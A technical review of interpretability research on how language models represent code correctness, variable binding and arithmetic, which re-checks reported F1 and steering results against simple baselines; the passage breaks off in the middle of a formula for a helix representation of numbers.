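The scores are less impressive than they look. There were more than 400,000 candidate latents before the filter, and even if all of them were noise, the largest t-statistic would be around 4.5. Tahimic and Cheng describe latents with a high separation as switch-like, but a score of 0.221 only means that the latent fires before correct programs 22 percentage points more often than before incorrect ones. For example, it could fire before 60 percent of the correct programs and 38 percent of the incorrect ones.

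They describe latent 5441 as activating on anomalies such as null values, which they infer from the tokens it promotes. But a latent doesn't have to activate on those tokens. They also take the foreign words among the promoted tokens as a sign that the latent mixes unrelated concepts, although one of those words means "none" in Japanese.

### Does the error latent beat a constant guess?

Tahimic and Cheng report that latent 5441 predicts wrong programs reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged programs that are really wrong, with recall $R$, the share of wrong programs that get flagged:

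$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The latent that detects incorrect programs has a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. Latent 14439, which is meant to detect correct programs, has a precision of 0.362, a recall of 0.828 and an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude from this difference that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no corresponding representation of correct code.

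A detector that flags every program without looking at anything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share $p$ of wrong programs. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

With 29.9 percent of programs passing, $p$ is 0.701 and the constant guess scores 0.824, slightly more than the latent. The percentages in the paper match a test set of 388 programs, 272 wrong and 116 right, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

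| Rule | Wrong programs selected (of 272) | Right programs selected (of 116) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 5441 calls the program wrong | 268 | 113 | 0.821 |
| Call every program wrong | 272 | 116 | 0.824 |
| Latent 14439 calls the program right | 169 | 96 | 0.504 |
| Call every program right | 272 | 116 | 0.460 |

Latent 5441 flags 381 of the 388 programs, and four of the seven it does not flag are wrong. If a program is flagged when the latent's strength exceeds a threshold, the latent must have been active at the end of nearly every prompt, yet it fires on less than 2 percent of general text. This pattern would fit a latent for programming exercises, or for prompts in this format, at least as well as a latent for errors.

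Latent 14439 does beat its constant guess. Of the programs it selects, 36 percent are right, compared with 16 percent of the 123 it doesn't select. Because the other 84 percent of those 123 are wrong, the absence of a selection is a better warning of faulty code than latent 5441. It would still miss most errors, catching only 103 of the 272.

Tahimic and Cheng also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both latents score about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.03 for this many programs, so they probably carry some information about which problems the model will fail. But they carry about the same amount, and the share of wrong programs is enough to explain the gap between their F1 scores.

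Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. As Tahimic and Cheng raised it from 0 to 1.4, the F1 of the error latent rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They take this as evidence that errors remain detectable however randomly the model writes. But the latent's activation comes from the prompt, so it is the same at every temperature, and only the programs change. By the same calculation as before, always guessing that the program is wrong would also give an F1 of 0.986 if about 97 percent of the programs were wrong, which is plausible for a small model at such a high temperature.

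The chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solves 38.4 percent of the problems. Latent 5441 detects its incorrect solutions with an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.762 for labeling every solution incorrect. Tahimic and Cheng conclude from this result and from steering that the mechanism persists after chat tuning, but an F1 advantage of 0.01 is little support for that.

The latents may simply predict how difficult the problem is. Comparing them with the length of the description, or with the probability the model assigns to its own program, would help rule this out. Another option is to generate many programs for the same prompt and read the latents at the end of each one. If a latent separates the correct programs from the incorrect ones, the difficulty of the problem can't be the reason.

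A model may still have information about whether its code is right, even though the result for single latents was weak. *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, presented in April 2026, extracts a representation of correctness from the internal states of four language models. Ranking programs by this representation worked better than ranking them by their probability or by the models' stated confidence. The information may be spread over many latents, or the dictionaries may have missed part of it.

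### Steering fixes 11 programs and breaks 17

To test whether the latents influence the code, Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the latents' directions to the residual stream. For latent 11225, which is supposed to favour correct programs, they chose a strength of 29 because it fixed the most incorrect ones. In the test set, steering at this strength fixed 4.04 percent of the incorrect programs (11) and broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones (17). The share of correct programs fell from about 30 percent to a little over 28 percent. A strength chosen for the highest net gain might have done better.

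Some of the fixes are real improvements. When asked for a function that counts how often each character occurs in a string, the model without steering wrote one that returned zero for every character. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted them correctly. Tahimic and Cheng point out that the latent mostly promotes formatting tokens, so a reader would not have expected such a change from the list of tokens it promotes.

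However, almost any disturbance to the model might fix a few programs. A small one can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the program, and some of the new programs will happen to pass. The reported significance of the fixes ($p < 0.001$) is relative to a baseline of no change. An unsteered model that always picks the most likely token writes the same program every time, so even a single fix would exceed that baseline.

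A control latent gives a better idea of how many fixes happen by accident. Tahimic and Cheng used latent 4801 in layer 1, which doesn't distinguish right from wrong programs. In a separate experiment, removing its direction from the model fixed 15 of 272 wrong programs (5.5 percent). This was more than steering fixed with the latent chosen for the purpose, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because removal and steering are different interventions.

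Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error latent predicts a mistake, which would protect programs that are already correct. Using latent 5441 as the trigger would hardly help, because it flags all but three of the correct programs. Steering only the 123 programs that latent 14439 doesn't select might work a little better. If the same rates held among those programs, this would fix about four and break about three.

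Latent 2853, chosen to make programs wrong, needed a strength of 287 and made the model repeat the digit 8. It is in the last layer, where adding a direction mostly raises the scores of certain tokens. Filling a program with eights breaks it, but this doesn't show how the model comes to write faulty code. Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score failed to find a useful latent for errors.

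They also measured where the model attends at the end of the prompt. Steering with latent 11225 increased the share of attention on the tests by 14.60 percentage points, and steering with latent 2853 reduced it by 12.69 points. The share on the problem description fell in both cases, by at most 8 points. They conclude that good code depends on attending to the tests, and recommend prompts with concrete test examples instead of elaborate descriptions.

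That advice may well be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The two steering strengths differ by a factor of ten, and the steering that increased attention to the tests also reduced the number of correct programs. It would be more direct to compare how much the unsteered model attends to the tests before writing correct and incorrect programs, or to delete the tests from the prompt.

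### Removing the direction stops the model from writing code

The most dramatic result comes from removing the direction of latent 11225 altogether. Tahimic and Cheng changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none of them could write along that direction. With the direction $d$ scaled to length 1, each output $v$ becomes

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

After this change, 83.6 percent of the previously correct programs (97) were wrong, compared with 19.0 percent (22) when they removed the control direction. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. They conclude that such directions are necessary for generating correct code.

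But the model's output degraded to task-relevant comments or empty strings, not programs with mistakes. Tahimic and Cheng write that the model keeps its knowledge of the task but cannot produce executable code. The direction therefore seems necessary for writing code at all, which is a weaker claim than being necessary for correctness. A model that had lost only its ability to tell correct code from incorrect code should still write functions that run but return wrong answers.

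The prompt's format may have contributed. It ends in `# Solution:`, which is a comment, so the model has to start a new line and switch to code. Without a direction that promotes spaces and tabs, it might fail to make that switch or to indent the code. This explanation isn't perfect, because the latent also promotes comments, which the damaged model still writes. It would be easy to test by ending the prompt inside a function, after `def f(x):` and an indented line. One could also check whether programs that were wrong from the start turn into comments too.

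Removing a direction also affects more than one latent. In the toy dictionary with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, deleting $d_3$ turns an output of $(1, 0)$ into $(0.64, -0.48)$, which removes part of what latent 1 represents. Ablating latent 11225 alone would do less damage to what other latents represent.

Ablating a latent can have side effects if the latent does different things at different strengths. A commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers the case where the Claude latent represents code errors only when it activates most strongly. Ablating it would then also impair some of the model's unrelated abilities.

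Removing the latents meant to represent errors helped little. Deleting the direction of latent 2853 fixed 6 of the 272 wrong programs (2.2 percent), fewer than the 15 that the control fixed. None of these experiments identifies a latent in Gemma 2 2B that causes faulty code.

### Buggy and patched Java functions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B finished code, so that the latents could respond to an actual bug. They ran the same procedure on both models, using Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. Each pair in the data contained a buggy Java function and its patched version.

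For every layer, they encoded both versions and calculated how much each latent $j$ differed between them, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{patched}_i) \right|$$

They kept the $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_j$ and trained a random forest on them to predict whether a single function is buggy. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the prediction. The language models needed no further training.

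The absolute value in the formula is a weakness. Suppose one latent is stronger by 2 in half of the buggy functions and weaker by 2 in the other half, while another is stronger by 1 in all of them. The first gets the higher $\Delta_j$, although only the second changes in a consistent direction. The ranking therefore finds latents that are sensitive to edits in general, not just to bug fixes.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the bugs | Functions in the test set | Reported F1 |
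|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 2023 commits in 55 projects | about 36 | 0.89 (Gemma 2 2B) |
| Defects4J | 488 | 17 open-source projects | about 195 | 0.76 (GPT-2 small) |
| HumanEval | 162 | inserted artificially | about 65 | 0.67 (Gemma 2 2B) |

Half of the functions are buggy, so calling all of them buggy gives an F1 of 0.667. The HumanEval result is no better than this. The other two results are clearly better, though 0.89 comes from only about 36 functions, so each one changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points.

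Melo and colleagues describe a training and a test set for the forests but no third set for choosing the layer and $k$, so chance may also have somewhat inflated the best scores. If 26 classifiers guessed at random on 36 functions, the best of them would get about two thirds right. The reported scores are well above that, but the example gives an idea of how much choosing the best layer on the test set could raise them.

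The random forests trained on Gemma's latents beat every baseline on all three datasets. The baselines included nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests that used weighted token counts, and three fine-tuned language models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT). The comparison on GitBug-Java isn't very demanding, since the language models were fine-tuned on only about 144 functions. The token-count forests also had 5,000 input columns, whereas the ranking by $\Delta_j$ had already used the pairs to remove most of the latents.

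A more informative baseline would be the same forest trained on the original activations, without a dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes similar comparisons for other classification tasks, including some with little data or mislabelled examples. Without that baseline, the Java results show only that the models' activations contain useful information, not that a dictionary makes it easier to use.

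#### Token counts and the first layer

Melo and colleagues examined layer 0 more closely, where the random forest for Gemma relied on fewer latents than the one for GPT-2 small. They think this supports the idea that Gemma represents the meaning of code more strongly, particularly in its early layers. But the importances in a random forest always add up to 1, however accurate the forest is, so their concentration on a few latents doesn't show that those latents are good at finding bugs.

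Layer 0 is also an odd place to look for the meaning of code. Bloom's layer 0 latents can't use context, so a classifier trained on them can learn which tokens a function contains but not how they interact. Gemma Scope's layer 0 latents are computed after the first layer has run, so they can use some context, but probably not enough to determine what a function does. If bug detection works at this depth, it mostly shows that buggy and patched functions contain different tokens.

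In one of the paper's examples, a function builds a database address and adds a slash even when there is no database name. The patch moves the slash into the `if` block that adds the name. The patched version has one fewer `+=`, one fewer semicolon and one more `+`, so counting tokens is enough to tell the two versions apart. Across many projects, fixes may often add a check for missing values, in which case counting `if` and `null` tokens would also help.

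Latent 6111 in GPT-2 small fires strongly where this function joins strings. Melo and colleagues interpret this as the model locating the risky code, but correct functions join strings too. Their example for Gemma, latent 1987 in layer 0, fires on tokens involved in conditional logic. Both could easily be syntax latents whose activity happens to change when someone edits the code.

#### Transfer between datasets

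To see whether the classifiers learned something general, Melo and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. They measured the relative change

$$\Delta = \frac{F_1(\text{target}) - F_1(\text{source})}{F_1(\text{source})}$$

The classifiers for GPT-2 small lost more performance than Gemma's when moved to HumanEval, and Gemma's were more consistent overall. Melo and colleagues infer from this that Gemma's latents capture general properties of code instead of quirks of a dataset. However, a classifier that labels everything buggy scores 0.667 on every balanced dataset, so its relative change is zero, which looks like perfect transfer. Gemma's score of 0.67 on HumanEval is very close to this value, so the absolute scores on the new datasets matter more than the relative changes.

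The comparison between the models is mixed in other ways too. GPT-2 small did well on Defects4J, by far the largest of the three datasets, even though many of the latents in Bloom's dictionaries mainly reconstruct common tokens. If the task required understanding what the code does, GPT-2 small should do much worse than Gemma.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may reflect surface patterns such as token statistics. They cite Heap and others, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got latents that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Running the bug experiment on an untrained model would show how much of the result depends on what the model has learned.

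The pairs would also allow a stricter test, in which a classifier sees both versions of a function and has to pick the buggy one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the topic of the function couldn't help. Restricting the test to pairs with the same tokens in a different order, such as `a - b` and `b - a`, would make token counts useless too. A latent whose activation still differed between the versions would have to respond to token order.

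### Newer work on bugs and vulnerabilities

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied attribution graphs to the same problem in *CodeCircuit*. They had the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B solve MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++, and used the Gemma Scope transcoders to build a graph for each line of code. They summarised each graph's shape in numbers, such as how many latents were active and how densely they were connected, and used a set of decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the line was correct. They report that this worked better than methods based on the model's output probabilities or on its internal states as a whole.

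One of the numbers compares the influence of the transcoders' errors with the influence of their latents:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{total influence of error nodes}}{\text{total influence of latents}}$$

An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. He and colleagues take a high $\eta$ as a sign that the model relies on opaque shortcuts for that line. It could equally mean that the line is unusual and the dictionary covers it badly, in which case the high $\eta$ would reflect a limit of the transcoder, not how the model reached its answer.

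The number of active latents differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. If both groups were normally distributed, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, not much higher than the 0.6 for Tahimic and Cheng's latents. The difference may depend on how long or complicated a line is, since complicated lines probably activate more latents and contain more mistakes. The labels may also be unreliable, because they come from GPT-4o's judgement of each line and not from running the code.

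He and colleagues also changed particular nodes in the graph and report that this corrected faulty code. This is closer to a causal test than prediction is, but the changes are useful only if they leave most correct lines intact. As with Tahimic and Cheng's steering, an evaluation therefore needs to count both the lines the changes repair and the lines they break.

Their classifier uses the shape of a graph and ignores what the individual latents represent, so it could predict errors well even if no latent represented errors. Such a latent might well be missing, given how dictionaries are trained. *SAGE* (2026), which uses an SAE to detect security vulnerabilities, points out that signs of a vulnerability are faint and rare compared with those of syntax. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations loses little by leaving out the signs of a vulnerability.

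Other steering methods also seem better at making code worse than at improving it. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) had models choose between secure and insecure versions of code while adding or subtracting a security direction. Adding and subtracting both worked best in layers 13 to 15, but pushing a model towards the insecure version was easier. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports fewer vulnerabilities and more correct programs after steering attention heads, which suggests that latents aren't the only place to intervene.

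Tahimic and Cheng's choice of latents may also have limited their results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that SAE latents steer much better than earlier work had reported when labelled datasets, rather than a language model's descriptions, are used to determine what each latent represents. Even then, steering did not fully match simply asking the model for the desired output. Tahimic and Cheng also used labelled data, but they chose latents by how often the latents fired, not by how they affected the code. A fairer test of steering would be to try a few dozen candidates on a separate set of problems and keep the one with the best net result. Prompting the model to check the code against the tests would be a natural baseline.

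## Do latents track the value of a variable through a program?

To find a bug, a model often has to work out what a variable holds on a given line. There seems to be no study showing that a latent in Gemma, Llama or Pythia represents such a value. Some latents do respond to how a program uses a variable, and experiments without SAEs show that models can connect a variable's name with its value.

Consider this program:

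```
x = 3
y = x
x = 7
print(y)
```

It prints 3, because `y` got its value before `x` changed. A latent that fires on `y` in the last line could be responding to at least four things:

- the name, which is just the token `y`
- the role, meaning what the program does with the variable at this point (assigns to it, reads it or passes it to a function)
- the type or scope, meaning that `y` is an integer and that the whole program can use it
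- the current value, 3

Three small edits help tell these apart. One renames `y` to `total` in both places, another swaps lines 2 and 3 so that the program prints 7, and the third changes the 3 to a 5.

| Latent for | Rename `y` | Swap lines 2 and 3 | Change 3 to 5 | Also fires on `x` in line 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the name `y` | stops firing | no change | no change | no |
| variables passed to a function | no change | no change | no change | no |
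| integer variables | no change | no change | no change | yes |
| the value 3 | no change | stops firing | stops firing | yes |

The table has a last column because the edits can't separate role from type. Changing the 3 to the text `"three"` would also separate them, since it should turn off the integer latent and leave the role latent on. Putting the four lines inside a function could test for scope.

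Swapping the lines is the best test of whether a latent tracks a value, because the program keeps the same tokens. A latent that fires whenever a 3 occurred earlier would stay on. If a latent turns off, changing the 7 to a 3 in the swapped program should turn it on again. If it stays off, it was probably responding to the order of the lines.

Where the experimenter reads the latent also matters. At the `y` in `y = x`, the model hasn't yet processed the `x`, so the latent could only reflect the assigned value at a later token.

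### Latents for what a variable does

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) is the most thorough SAE study of variables. It uses "role" in a broader sense, taken from Jorma Sajaniemi's classification of eleven ways a variable can behave over a whole program. A stepper runs through predictable values, as a loop counter does. A gatherer builds up a total, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far. None of these roles depends on the number the variable holds at a given moment.

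Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that found these roles in 1.7 million variables from 126,926 source files. They then paired variables that have a role with similar ones that don't, and used activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B to try to tell them apart. In a second test, they edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and checked whether the original scored higher than the edited version. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both tests. A probe here is a simple linear predictor trained on activations or latents.

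| Predictor | Matched variables (AUROC) | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| Probe on 64 latents | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| Best single latent | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

The models clearly carry information about roles, but single latents capture only part of it. In the second test, a classifier that used only short character sequences from the code scored 0.750, better than the single latents in any of the five models. The SAE's reconstruction also did worse than the original activations, so the dictionaries had lost some of the relevant information altogether.

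The probes on the original activations have limits too. With a fixed threshold, they still assigned the role to 68 to 71 percent of the variables that had lost it. When Vasson and colleagues gave the variables neutral names, AUROC fell by only 1.7 percentage points at most, but comments and other names stayed in place.

These scores were measured at an extra copy of the variable's name, inserted after the statement that uses it. At the variable's original position, one layer's probes did little better than guessing (0.495 to 0.594), while at the end of the statement they reached 0.790 to 0.915. This is expected of a model that processes text from left to right.

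Some of the latents they describe in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B seem to represent concepts broader than a variable's role. Latent 3404 fires on code that updates a minimum, but also on "lowest fares" in an advertisement. Latent 4648 fires on loop counters and on prose about counting. The closest thing to a type latent is 11436, which Neuronpedia labels "boolean data types". It fires on lines such as `ret = False` and on English text about "a boolean". These examples all contain an obvious word like "False" or "boolean", so the latent could be responding only to surface text. A better test would be whether it fires when code reads a variable several lines after setting it from a comparison, as in `done = a < b`.

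Steering with representative latents in Gemma 2 2B produced the missing role in only 10 to 19 percent of the eligible programs. Steering with stepper latents made calls to `range` more common by 20 percentage points, so these latents may partly promote syntax that often goes with loops. Removing the directions of the selected latents made the role disappear in 41 of 91 cases, but only 2 of those 41 programs passed their tests. As with Tahimic and Cheng's removal experiment, much of the effect may come from general damage to the code the model writes.

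Vasson and colleagues also cite North and others, who found that the same attention heads convey variable types in three programming languages. Type information may therefore be easier to find in attention than in a dictionary of the residual stream.

The public dictionaries could still contain an unnoticed latent that tracks a variable's value. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 Gemma Scope latents by their automated labels and finds that many concern programming, but it doesn't describe any that follows a variable. Such labels are often too broad to show whether a latent does this.

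### How models connect names with values

Researchers call the connection between a name and its value, or between a thing and its property, binding. Much of the work on binding uses short English texts instead of code. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used contexts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked the model for Bob's city. They propose that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both the person and the country. For country $a$ in pair $k$, the activation would be

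$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. Adding it to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the countries alone.

In LLaMA 30B, this reduced accuracy on the original pairs from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now gave Alice's answer for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

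Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the capitals task's own tags and 31 percent for random ones.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) study actual variable assignments in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a model with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 450,000 programs of 17 lines. Each line except the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable. The last line names a variable whose value the model must give, and that value can be up to four steps away. The model learned to answer more than 99.9 percent of new programs correctly.

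They changed the digit at the start of a chain and used activation patching to see where the new digit mattered. In most programs, attention heads copied it from one assignment in the chain to the next, and one head in layer 8 worked on two successive steps. They also found 10 dimensions that represent the digit and 26 that represent the variable's name. Swapping only the digit dimensions between two programs produced the intended answer 92.17 percent of the time, compared with 87.08 percent for the name dimensions.

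This is the clearest example of a model holding a variable's value, but the model performed only this task and kept a shortcut from early in training for programs whose answer is on the first line. Wu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Davies and others traced the lookup of variable values in arithmetic problems to nine attention heads and one MLP in LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model.

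#### Position, name and pointer

Tags that depend on order become unreliable when there are many pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, which can change the answer from "tea" in three ways:

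- "Jam" means that the activation carried a position, since Ann comes second in the second text and Joe is second in the first.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the answer itself.

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 pairs or larger groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. There the model relied more on the name or the pointer. To predict the model's answers after such a swap, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each candidate $i$ a score

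$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the candidates that the position, name and pointer favour. The position term is a bell curve, so it also favours the neighbours of $i_P$, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between this formula's predictions and the model's probabilities was 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly less than giving every candidate the same probability.

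#### What happens when a value changes

The third line of the example program, `x = 7`, gives `x` a new value. None of these studies tests reassignment in code on Gemma or Llama, but two use texts about boxes whose contents change.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, asked models what Box R contains after a rabbit in Box R is swapped with a sock in Box S. Their patching experiments suggest that the model keeps the original pairs and accounts for the swap when the question comes, rather than updating both boxes at the swap. In the 9B Gemma model, keeping only 38 of the 672 attention heads gave 89 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the whole model and 34 percent for random sets of heads.

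Next they copied only the attention pattern of certain heads, taking it from a text in which the answer was in a different position. This raised the logit of the object at that position by 6.79. When the other text had different objects but the same positions, the copied pattern raised the logit of that text's answer by only 0.26. These heads therefore determine where the model looks up the answer and carry little information about the object itself.

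Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion with longer sequences of changes, mostly in CodeLlama-13B. Just before the answer, probes could tell which objects were in the box in question with almost 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Probes for the contents of every box stayed below 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant information when the question arrives, without keeping track of what is in every box.

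When the text said to remove a hat from Box 0, although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84 percent of cases. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a "remove" tag placed on the object regardless of the box. Erasing the tag in one layer restored the object in 66 percent of the failures. The larger Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake in 49 percent of cases.

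If Gemma and Llama handle programs in the same way, `x = 7` doesn't overwrite anything, and the models look up the value of `y` only at `print(y)`. A search that reads activations right after each assignment could then miss latents that track a variable's value.

### Why a value may have no latent of its own

A model can therefore bind names to values without any latent for "`y` is 3", partly because the 3 can stay where it first occurred until a later token attends to it. A head attends from the later token to the earlier one when the later token's query vector matches the earlier token's key vector. Oh and Demberg found that Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. An SAE on the residual stream could miss this query-key match, and so could an attribution graph, because it freezes attention patterns.

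The tags are another reason. A latent for "second pair in the text" would probably have no obvious label, since its top texts would have little in common. In the four-line program, its activation might change when the lines swap but not when the 3 becomes a 5. This pattern isn't in the table above, and an experimenter looking for values would discard the latent even if the model needed it to find the right number.

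Many variables can also share the same few dimensions. The small model by Wu and colleagues handles 26 letters and 10 digits with 26 dimensions for names and 10 for digits. A dictionary with one latent for every letter-digit combination would need 260 latents. Separate latents for the name and the digit could describe each assignment, but neither alone would show which value belongs to `y`. Feng and Steinhardt's tags seem to form a continuous space where mixtures of tags also work as tags. As with the weekday circle, a dictionary could split this space into latents that look meaningless individually.

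Even a latent that follows the printed value might not affect the output. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, ran short Python programs with one-digit answers through Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each layer, they checked whether a linear probe could read the answer from the last token. They also moved that token's activation into a prompt without the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. When both methods worked, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers earlier on average, or 38 percent of the model's depth. Across 16 models, including some from the Llama family, the gap was between 24 and 42 percent of the depth. A value latent from a layer in this gap would pass all the tests in the table, but changing it might not affect what the model prints.

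The model by Wu and colleagues would be a good test of whether SAEs can represent variable values at all. They already know which dimensions hold the digit, so an SAE trained on the same activations should find latents for it. If it doesn't, the absence of value latents in Gemma Scope would be weak evidence that Gemma doesn't track values.

### Binding in GPT-2 small

None of these binding experiments used GPT-2 small. The closest work is a circuit by Wang and others, which *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites as an example of activation patching. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to find the name that occurs only once and copy it, but it doesn't have to connect either name with a value. The greater-than circuit also looks up an earlier number, but it has only one start year to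 find.

GPT-2 small probably has enough parameters for the task, since the model that Wu and colleagues trained has less than a third as many. But that model was trained on almost half a million programs of exactly this kind. Before anyone searches Bloom's dictionaries for value latents, it would be worth checking whether GPT-2 small can correctly complete a program with two variables, such as `x = 3; y = 7; print(x)  # prints`, more often than it would by guessing one of the two numbers.

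## How do Llama, Pythia and Gemma add numbers, and what do latents show of it?

Sums are easier to study than programs because each sum has one right answer, an experimenter can test every pair of numbers below 100, and several open models get most of these sums right. Researchers have traced addition to single neurons in Llama and Pythia models, and have compared those neurons with latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

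Much of this work finds periodic signals for numbers. A signal with period 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 26, so it gives only the last digit. A signal with period 2 only separates odd numbers from even ones. Another kind of signal changes slowly as numbers get larger, so it gives a number's approximate size. The weekday circles in GPT-2 small are a similar structure with a period of seven.

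### Successor heads and latents for the last digit

The simplest addition is adding one. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that turn a token into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "12" into "13". They tested each head without running the whole model. They took a token's vector after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrix the head applies to whatever it attends to, and converted the result into logits:

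$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $W_E$ turns the token $t$ into a vector, $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix and $W_U$ scores the possible next tokens. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other weekday. To count as a successor head, it must succeed on more than half of a set of tokens that includes the numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

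They then took the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B and trained an SAE on the vectors it reads. For each number, they looked for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5 percent of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same latent. Averaging over 100 training runs of the SAE gave ten directions, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. Passing $f_6$ alone through the head promotes numbers that end in 7.

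These "mod 10" latents respond to words as well as digits. Gould and colleagues found $f_2$ in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained only on numerals to predict the last digit was also right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters. The mod 10 latents are shallow by the test used for GPT-2 small's latents, because each depends on a single token. But a shallow latent can still represent something fairly abstract, since you can't tell from the spelling of "February" that it is the second month.

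The directions can also change what the head does. Starting from the vector for "fifth", Gould and colleagues removed $f_5$ and added $f_7$:

$$\text{MLP}_0(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The head then promoted "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53 percent of cases for months and 89 percent for the numbers 20 to 29. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards values above its input, and the ten directions lack this bias. The head must therefore also use other information about numbers. The edits didn't work for days or letters.

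In a sample of ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the improvement in prediction that Gould and colleagues traced to the head. The head also helps to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager". It can only add one, so a model needs some other way to combine two numbers in a sum like 36 + 59.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models. Each number in that range is a single token in all three. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, answered 80.5 percent of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0 percent.

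They propose that the activation at a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

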